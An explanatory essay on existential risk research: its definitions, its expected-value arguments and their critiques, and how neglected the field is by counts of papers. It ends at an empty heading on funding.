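# Existential risk research: its neglect, and the problem of threats no one has yet conceived

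## What is existential risk, and who studies it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and a small academic field, existential risk studies, has since formed around it.

In *Where Are They?*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Bostrom (2008) explains why he hopes that probes to Mars will find no trace of life. He lists several existential risks, among them a nuclear war fought with much larger stockpiles than today's, a genetically engineered superbug, an asteroid impact, a superintelligent machine with destructive goals and a permanent totalitarian regime. Since people had conceived many of these only in recent decades, he thinks it plausible that there are more "that we have not yet thought of". He calls the study of such risks "an extremely important albeit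 rather neglected field of inquiry". The essay's main question is why no other civilization is visible from Earth. If some catastrophe explains this, Bostrom argues, it must be one that destroys virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would get lucky and escape them. A better candidate would be a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

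In the passage, Bostrom claims that the field is important and neglected, that the list of threats is probably incomplete, and that only some threats could be universal. In the essay, he gives no argument for the first claim, a single clause for the second, and a paragraph for the third.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The original definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which classifies risks by their scope (one person, a locality or group, or all of humanity) and their intensity (endurable or terminal). A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and genocide is terminal for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent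 to count. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled the world for ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom counts it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reorganized the classification around "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Humanity might go extinct before reaching this state, or survive but never reach it, for instance because civilization collapses and does not recover. It might reach maturity in an irreparably flawed way that wastes most of what was possible, or reach it without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards. Bostrom acknowledges that the last two classes depend on a value judgment, because calling a future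 flawed requires some view of what a good one would be. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, trace his early framework to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits, and note that few people outside the field share that goal.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition that omits technological maturity: an existential risk is one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says this could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an irreversible dystopia. He also explains that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, a point that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses.

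Extinction can therefore happen without existential catastrophe, and the reverse, as Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. *Homo sapiens* could disappear without any catastrophe if it evolved into, or gave way to, beings with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. Conversely, a nuclear war or a pandemic would be an existential catastrophe without extinction if it left a small population living at subsistence level and no advanced civilization ever emerged again. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would cause both.

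Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which popularized the term, applied it to anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale. The editors deliberately left the lower limit vague, somewhere between 10,000 deaths, which would not qualify, and 10 million, which would. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe by this standard but came nowhere near being an existential one. Bostrom points out that it scarcely shows on a graph of world population over the last century.

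The United States Code defines "existential risk" more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress adopted this definition in 2022, and it would not cover a permanent world dictatorship.

### Natural and anthropogenic risk

Natural risks include asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. Anthropogenic risks come from human activity, above all from technology. Most researchers in the field think anthropogenic risks make up much more of the total, and Ord holds that they exceed all natural risks combined. They think so partly because humanity has survived natural hazards for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If those hazards had carried even a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk is presumably far lower. No such record exists for nuclear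 weapons, which are about eighty years old, or for technologies that nobody has built yet.

The border between the two groups is blurred. A new disease may begin in an animal, but travel, the food trade and dense cities determine how far it spreads. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's literature, notes that some researchers now challenge the idea of a "natural" global catastrophe. The distinction is still useful for estimating probabilities, because it separates hazards with a long track record from those with almost none.

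### Measured, poorly understood and unconceived threats

Threats also differ in how much anyone knows about them. Scientists have described and measured the threat of asteroid impact. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. A body would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across to cause human extinction, and impacts of that size are rarer. These figures are based on observation, though their exact values are open to dispute.

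Nuclear winter is a threat that scientists have described but still understand poorly. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, above the level where rain could wash it out, and stay there for years, dimming the sun and ruining harvests all over the world. Scientists are much less sure how much smoke a real war would produce, how cold it would get and whether anyone would survive. Bostrom counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk partly because nobody can be sure it would leave survivors.

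Bostrom uses "risk" here in a subjective sense, relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk in 1945 because the people deciding whether to run the test could not yet rule it out.

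An unconceived threat is one that no one has described. Nobody can worry about it specifically, as the builders of the atomic bomb worried about igniting the atmosphere. An estimate of risk can include it only by assigning a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on our list". In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists "Something unforeseen" under each of his four headings and remarks that it would be foolish to be confident of having anticipated every significant risk.

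That entry covers two kinds of threat. Some unconceived threats may already be possible, as nuclear winter probably was for a time. The American and Soviet arsenals had been growing for decades before scientists described the effect in the early 1980s. Until then, Ord recounts, concern about the aftermath of a nuclear war had centred on fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Other threats depend on technology that does not yet exist, as thermonuclear war did in 1850, when nobody could have described it.

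The two call for different evidence. A threat that is possible today has had at least some opportunity to strike, so the fact that it hasn't is worth something, and a researcher who looked in the right place could find it with present knowledge. Neither is true of a threat that depends on a future discovery. (A threat can depend on future technology and still be conceived. The self-replicating robots that Bostrom feared in 2002 did not exist, but he could describe them, and so they belong with the poorly understood.)

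### Expected value and observation selection effects

Almost every argument about these risks uses the idea of expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that one programme will certainly save 1,000 lives, and that another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. The second saves 800,000 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If the chance is really 1 in 100 million, the expected figure drops to 80, and the first programme is better. Nobody has a good way to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100 million when the disaster has never happened, and much of the dispute about existential risk stems from this difficulty.

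Existential catastrophe can also be defined by expected value. Greaves considers a totalitarian takeover of the whole world that looks permanent. If a catastrophe requires that the value of the future is actually lost, an observer just after the takeover cannot know whether one has occurred, because the regime may yet fall. Beard and Torres report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 to count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value. On that definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe from the day it happens, even if humanity later escapes.

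An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only surviving observers can collect it. This bias affects the argument that natural risk is low because humanity has survived for 200,000 years. Imagine 1,000 Earth-like planets, on each of which intelligent life will appear unless a natural disaster sterilizes the planet first. Under a mild theory, disasters sterilize 100 of them; under a harsh theory, 990. Observers then arise on 900 planets under the mild theory and 10 under the harsh one, but all of them look back on an unbroken record of survival. The record is the same under both theories, so it cannot show by itself which is true. Bostrom's version of this conclusion assumes there are enough planets for some observers to exist either way. He leaves open how much it weakens the case for low natural risk. If disasters were very frequent, perhaps we should expect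 to find ourselves at an earlier, more primitive stage, but that depends on which observers we should compare ourselves with, and he knew of no settled answer. The case for low natural risk also rests on direct study of impacts, eruptions and similar hazards, which suggests that extinction from such causes within a century is very unlikely.

### How the field formed

Scientific concern about human extinction is fairly recent. According to Beard and Torres, most scientists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons around the turn of the nineteenth century. Beard and Torres add that scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill all of humanity, except the slow running-down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons changed this. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin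 of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs in 1957. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues publicized the idea of nuclear winter, drawing partly on a new hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had blocked the sunlight and killed the dinosaurs.

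These people mostly studied one danger at a time, usually the one closest to their own expertise. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie considered a wider range in *The End of the World* (1996), which also contains the most detailed defence of the "doomsday argument". Leslie asks readers to reason as if they had been drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose 100 billion have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half; if it is 100 trillion, the chance is one in a thousand. Being among the first 100 billion would then favour the smaller total by a factor of 500. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that some conditions for applying it to humanity do not hold. Beard and Torres report that people outside the field are generally sceptical of such reasoning.

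Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the threats together and counted lost potential alongside lost lives. The astronomer Martin Rees followed in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilization even odds of surviving the next hundred years. They think that estimate has little scientific value but credit the book with winning the subject an audience. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. By then effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had begun to bring in funds and recruits. Ord, one of its founders, brought the subject to a wider public in 2020 with *The Precipice*, where he put the risk of existential catastrophe over the following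 century at about one in six and warned that such figures cannot be precise.

Beard and Torres had the impression, for which they cite no survey, that by that time a large portion of the field's scholars, and perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists who gave great moral weight to the far future. They also describe a newer group, with members from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy, who focus less on the single event that might set off a catastrophe and more on what makes societies vulnerable to one. The literature now grows by about 150 documents a year and extends into economics, agriculture, climate modelling and psychology. Jehn and colleagues found that most of it still comes from the United States and Britain, and that a small group of authors writes many of the papers.

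## Why is research on existential risk thought important?

The best-known argument for research on existential risk is that an existential catastrophe would prevent future generations from ever living. A simpler argument is based only on people alive today and uses cost-benefit analysis, as governments do when deciding whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost.

### The long-future argument

The argument for existential risk research has four premises. Humanity could survive for a very long time, and in that time a vast number of people could live. An existential catastrophe would permanently close off that future. The chance of such a catastrophe is not negligible. People can lower the chance, and research helps them do it. If those future lives would also mostly be good, and a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, then even a slight reduction in the risk is worth an enormous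 amount.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the second premise at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. If 99 percent of today's roughly eight billion people died, the 80 million survivors might in time rebuild. If they died too, humanity would also lose "all the trillions who could come to exist", as Parfit's former student Ord puts it in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020).

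The comparison assumes that the survivors' descendants would eventually become as numerous as humanity would otherwise have been. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose work Chappell (2025) discusses in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, point out that standard population models often imply otherwise. In those models, a shock that destroys the same share of every factor of production permanently shrinks the population by that share. If a war destroyed 99 percent of every factor, including people, nearly all of the future population would be lost even if the remaining 1 percent of people survived, and Parfit's ranking would be wrong. Alexandrie and Eden warn that their calculations rest on extreme simplifications, but the assumption of recovery clearly needs defending.

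Bostrom quantified the argument in his 2013 paper. He assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

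He also gives a much larger estimate, 10^52 lives, which assumes that civilization spreads through space and runs minds on computers. Even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he writes, lowering the risk by 10^-20, or a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. A reader asks about this sum in the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and the sum does contain an error. One percent of 10^52 is 10^50, and multiplying that by 10^-20 gives 10^30 lives. Bostrom's phrase comes to 10^20, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, so any real dispute has to be about the premises.

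### The case that counts only people now alive

American agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

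Shulman and Thornley then cost a programme of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, diplomacy to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations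 are not counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the Department's main figure for the value of a life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio exceeds 20.

The weak point is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their most cautious figures, if the true effect were half as large, the programme would cost more than it was worth to Americans now alive. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer, because pandemics the size of COVID-19 have happened and nobody has to guess at the frequency of something unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost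 of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. To set a budget, he multiplies three numbers: the value of an average American's remaining life (about 180 times a year's consumption), the risk (about 1 percent), and the effectiveness of spending (he supposes that spending 1 percent more would lower the risk by 0.01 percent of its level). The result suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP a year. In his full model, which lets the inputs vary widely, the average optimum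 is above 8 percent. In most of the cases where spending isn't worthwhile, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, so here too the answer depends heavily on how effective spending is, which nobody has measured.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument for governments partly because they think the long-future argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to avoid slightly risky work. Voters would not accept that, but they might accept a programme that serves their own interests.

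### What research adds to spending on protection

Most of that $400 billion would buy protection. Research helps people decide which protection to buy, and sometimes whether to buy it at all. For example, Ord and others fear that technology for deflecting asteroids, once in use for mining or war, would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Research is also needed to find out whether ten degrees of warming is a realistic possibility, which building more sea walls would not tell us. Ord told Times Higher Education that most work on climate change leaves such worst outcomes aside.

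An example with invented figures shows the value of finding out early. A technology that is twenty years away has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause a $50 trillion disaster, and safeguards against the flaw would cost $4 trillion. A government that knew only these odds would go without the safeguards, because they cost more than the expected loss of $2.5 trillion. If a study could establish in advance whether the flaw is real, the government would pay for safeguards only if they were needed, at an expected cost of $200 billion, and would avoid the disaster. The study would therefore be worth $2.3 trillion, before subtracting its own cost.

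Much of that value depends on timing. Once the technology is in use everywhere, the same safeguards might cost $40 trillion, and the study would be worth only $500 billion. It would be worth nothing if nobody could withdraw or repair the technology by then, or if the government would ignore the result. It could also do harm if it showed someone how to exploit the flaw.

A government cannot commission a study of a flaw that nobody has thought of, but it could fund a broader search. If that search had a 1 in 100 chance of revealing this particular flaw in time, it would be worth up to $23 billion, though nobody knows whether the chance is anywhere near that high.

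### Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the intuitive view that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. He grants that future lives count fully and that expected value is the right guide, and he starts from a simple model he credits to Ord.

Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value, v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

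v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries; if r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r beyond it, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

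fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half of one century's value whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival then brings only five centuries on average, while halving a risk of 2 percent adds only one point, but survival brings fifty. Even removing this century's risk entirely could not be worth more than v, the value of one century.

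This greatly lowers Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If we keep his billion lives per century but assume a 20 percent risk in every century, the same cut in this century's risk is worth 50 lives. Bostrom's figure requires humanity to last for ten million centuries, and even with a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of lasting that long would be only about 1 in 22,000. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that leading models omit considerations of this kind and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

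Even so, v is large. On Bostrom's assumption, reducing this century's risk by 1% would be worth ten million lives. But if the model is right, minute reductions in risk do not outweigh everything else people could do.

Thorstad changes the model in several ways. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10 percent cut in this century's 20 percent risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v, and if it grows with the square of the distance, 4.5v. Cutting the risk by 10 percent in every century to come is worth only five-ninths of v. Letting the risk fall later on matters most. Sagan thought civilizations pass through a dangerous period after they acquire powerful technology, and that those that survive become much safer. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk if each dangerous century carries a risk of 20 percent.

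| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The figure of 16v, for example, comes from multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 and by 999, which gives about 16. The cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next, and if it does, it can expect 999 more centuries. A long dangerous period removes most of the benefit, because humanity will probably not reach the end of it whatever anyone does now.

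### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad doubts that later centuries will be much safer than this one. Future technology will presumably be more powerful than today's, so anyone who thinks technology has made this century dangerous needs a reason to expect later ones to be safer. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say little about how. He calculates that even if all nations acted as one, the largest countries would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do now. That might make them care twenty times as much about safety, but the risk has to fall by much more than that.

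Economists have offered a better-developed reason. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk might then rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster development shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage. The abstract of a newer version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), makes the stronger claim that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Thorstad objected mainly that an earlier version treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the threats that worry people most come from technology itself. He also objected that the result requires society to spend as much on safety as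 it is really worth. The later versions still rely on a planner who does so, but every country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

Another reply, in the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers of transition, which humanity faces once. If superintelligent AI is possible, building it may be very dangerous, but survivors need not face the same danger every century, and a benign system might protect them from other threats. Thorstad sets the AI argument aside as too large to settle in his paper.

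The post also points out that nobody knows the rate of risk, and this uncertainty greatly affects the estimated chance of long-term survival. A British government review of climate economics assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, which leaves about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01 percent the chance of surviving is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 percent, almost all of it from the lower rate.

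Chappell argues more generally that even a 1 percent credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply, unless an equally credible possibility cancels it out. Thorstad would therefore need to show more than that a safe future is unlikely. A 1 percent credence in the table's best case adds 1.6v, sixteen times what the constant-risk model gives for the same action. That is a substantial correction but still far below Bostrom's numbers, which require a much safer future.

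Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He says the claim that needs a 1 percent credence combines several claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no reason to start anywhere near 1 percent. Anyone can name other scenarios with immense stakes, he argues, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. He adds that if an argument appeals to a 1 percent chance three times, and all three must come true, the combined chance is one in a million. Chappell replies in the comments that Thorstad is assuming his own starting probabilities are correct, and that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with.

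That seems right, and it leaves the two of them at an impasse. But the future can be long even if the risk falls gradually, as a critic of Chappell's post came to accept in the discussion below it. Suppose the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, so that it is 1 percent in the hundredth century and 0.1 percent in the thousandth. The chance of surviving from the second century to the end of the Nth is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N, which equals 1/N. The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Such a decline is not absurd, since having survived for N centuries is some evidence that the risk per century is low. However, the total becomes enormous only if we include smaller and smaller chances of longer and longer futures.

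### Should tiny probabilities of vast value decide what people do?

Many people distrust expected value at this point. Someone who is sure of one more happy year of life could exchange it for a 99 percent chance of ten years, then exchange that for a 98 percent chance of a hundred, and so on, each time multiplying the reward by ten and losing 1 percent of the remaining chance. Each exchange looks like a good trade, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything at all is about 1 in 23,000.

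Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it recommends repeatedly trading a chance of a good outcome for a slightly smaller chance of a much better one, however small the chance becomes. They call a theory timid if it recommends stopping at some point. They find serious problems with both. The best-supported versions of utilitarianism are reckless about creating good lives. Under timid theories, the best choice can depend on events in distant parts of space and time that the choice cannot affect.

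One timid policy is to ignore any probability below a threshold. According to Reflective Altruism, the Marquis de Condorcet would have set the threshold at around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 in 10^16. Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the chances in question are not so small. They think it plausible that $1 billion of well-directed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets against a risk of 1 in a million. Thorstad answers that the chance is much smaller once it also accounts for doubts about whether the risk will fall, how large the future will be and which moral theory is right. The objection is therefore strongest against Bostrom's billionths of billionths and weak against Shulman and Thornley, whose programme needs only about a 1 in 1,000 chance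 of preventing a catastrophe.

### If nobody is born, who has lost anything?

Some people reject the long-future argument regardless of how many future people it counts. They hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a person who never exists has lost nothing. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is the death of everyone alive, and losing Parfit's last 1 percent adds 80 million deaths and little else. One difficulty for this view is that most people think it wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering. They count a possible person's suffering as a reason against creating that person, and it isn't obvious why a possible good life should count for nothing.

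Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field's most influential work takes one side of this question for granted. They trace the argument to total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximize the sum of well-being and therefore, other things equal, create more happy lives. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family that includes this theory, and results from public surveys vary with the wording of the question. They do not say that this makes the theory false. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, since people with very different moral views have reason to want the facts. Other theories also give reasons to prevent extinction, such as obligations between generations, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that these make the far future outweigh the present.

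Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still accept the cost-benefit argument, but discounting weakens that argument for distant threats. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 of a life saved today, and at 3 percent for about 1/19. A threat that depends on the technology of 2126 would count for very little. But a disaster in 2126 would kill people alive at the time, and their deaths would be bad for them on almost any moral view. The case for research on distant and still unconceived threats therefore depends heavily on whether those deaths should be discounted at all, which is a separate question from whether humanity ought to produce as many happy people as it can.

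## How neglected is the research, in papers and in money?

The case for spending more on existential risk depends partly on how much work people already do on it. A field can be neglected because it gets very little work, because it gets little work for the size of its problem, or because one more dollar or researcher would achieve a lot. These often go together, but not always. Suppose 50 people study a rare skin complaint and 5,000 study a disease that kills a million people a year. The skin complaint gets less work, but the disease has only one researcher for every 200 deaths a year, so it may well be more neglected for its size. And if those 5,000 are all waiting for the one laboratory that can run their tests, another researcher will achieve almost nothing.

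Someone choosing what to fund wants to know how much the next dollar would add, which is very hard to measure. A common shortcut is to assume that each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. On that assumption, the next dollar adds less as the total rises, so when a field grows from $10 million to $100 million a year, it adds a tenth of what it did before. Nearly all the published figures on existential risk are counts of papers or dollars, so funders have to infer the value of the next dollar from them.

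### Flies and beetles

The best-known evidence of neglect is a comparison with insects. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom complained, without giving figures, that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. An encyclopedia entry, *Extinction, Human*, repeats the claim. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom compared human extinction with dung beetles and snowboarding as subjects of academic papers. His Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg later made the dung beetle comparison too, and a Vox article repeated it for a wider public.

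Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called Bostrom's complaint wrong-headed, since somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists, and asked him to leave other legitimate research alone. That is a fair defence of people who study beetles, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's point, because there can be too few papers on extinction without there being too many on beetles.

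*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a forum post from February 2019, checked the claim by searching Google Scholar for work dated 2018 or later. "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" produced 1,830 results and "human extinction" 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940, and adding terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Dung beetles therefore had roughly one and a half to four times as many results, depending on which terms were included.

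The result depends on the search settings. When the author left out entries that Google Scholar lists only because other works cite them, the number of beetle papers fell to 1,080, while the count for the longest list of risk terms hardly changed and became the larger of the two. The author then read a sample of each. The beetle papers were all about beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk, and excluding those made the beetle count larger again. Adding "mass extinction" to the risk terms would have made the risk count more than twice the beetle count, but nearly all the papers using that phrase are about natural history.

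Even a perfect count of papers would leave out most of what people do about these dangers, such as negotiating arms treaties. As the post points out, governments and others outside science probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles. The author ends up more interested in how hard it is to join the field than in the count. A student can study beetles by taking some traps to a nearby national park, but one who wants to study extinction will find few courses, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods, so it is less clear what an extra person would add.

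### What a fuller search found

Jehn and colleagues made a much more careful count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437. Many were irrelevant, because people also write about the existential risk to a patient or to an industry. The team linked documents that cite the same sources, assuming that papers with similar references have similar subjects. Software then grouped the linked documents into clusters, and the team discarded the clusters that most members judged irrelevant. Roughly half the documents had too little overlap with the rest to be grouped, so the team looked through those by hand. The review of the clusters covers 1,105 documents.

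The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, which is growth of about 23 percent a year, or a doubling every three years and four months. These figures include some irrelevant documents, but a separate bibliography in which researchers tagged the relevant articles by hand shows the same trend. The one clear dip came in 2020, when scientific publishing as a whole did not fall. Only the cluster on pandemics grew that year, and Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers dropped other subjects to work on COVID-19.

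The size of the field is much less certain than its growth. The forum post found 940 Google Scholar results for thirteen months of work, several times what Jehn and colleagues found for all of 2023, even though the field had grown for another five years by then. Google Scholar covers more sources, and nobody had filtered the 940 results. Probably neither number is the true size of the field, and the growth within a single database is better evidence than either.

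Jehn and colleagues found ten clusters of papers: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI has the most papers, closely followed by climate change. Work in the field's first decade was mainly philosophical or about governance. The food security cluster, which covers how to feed people if a catastrophe blocks out the sun, began only in 2015.

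Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 percent of the publications. About three-quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Many of those ten work or worked at one of four organizations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The field has no journal of its own, and its few conferences are almost all held in Britain and the United States. The field is small enough for one centre to matter a good deal. The Cambridge centre produced 24 publications in 2022, according to *University of Cambridge* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's page about a grant to the centre. That is about a sixth of the total that Jehn and colleagues found for 2023, though some of the 24 may contain neither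 of the two search phrases.

Searching for those phrases also misses whole subjects. Scientists have studied nuclear war and nuclear winter for decades without calling them global catastrophic risks, so nuclear war does not appear as a cluster. Asteroids do not appear as one either. The search even misses a paper Jehn himself led, on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither phrase. Jehn and colleagues found no documents that explicitly examine war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. They were more surprised to find so little on the collapse of ecosystems, though a large community of researchers was working on that too before the field existed. AI presents a different problem, because much of the technical work on AI safety appears on online forums. One attempt to collect that work found only a small fraction in conventional academic outlets.

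So the figure of 150 papers a year omits most research on nuclear war and much of the research on AI. It best covers the study of existential and global catastrophic risks as a class, a field that Bostrom called neglected in his 2008 essay *Where Are They?* Jehn and colleagues consider that field firmly established and describe its yearly output as large. It may be large for a new academic specialty, but it is still only a few papers a week on everything that might destroy civilization, and some of those mention the subject only in passing.

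### How much money there is

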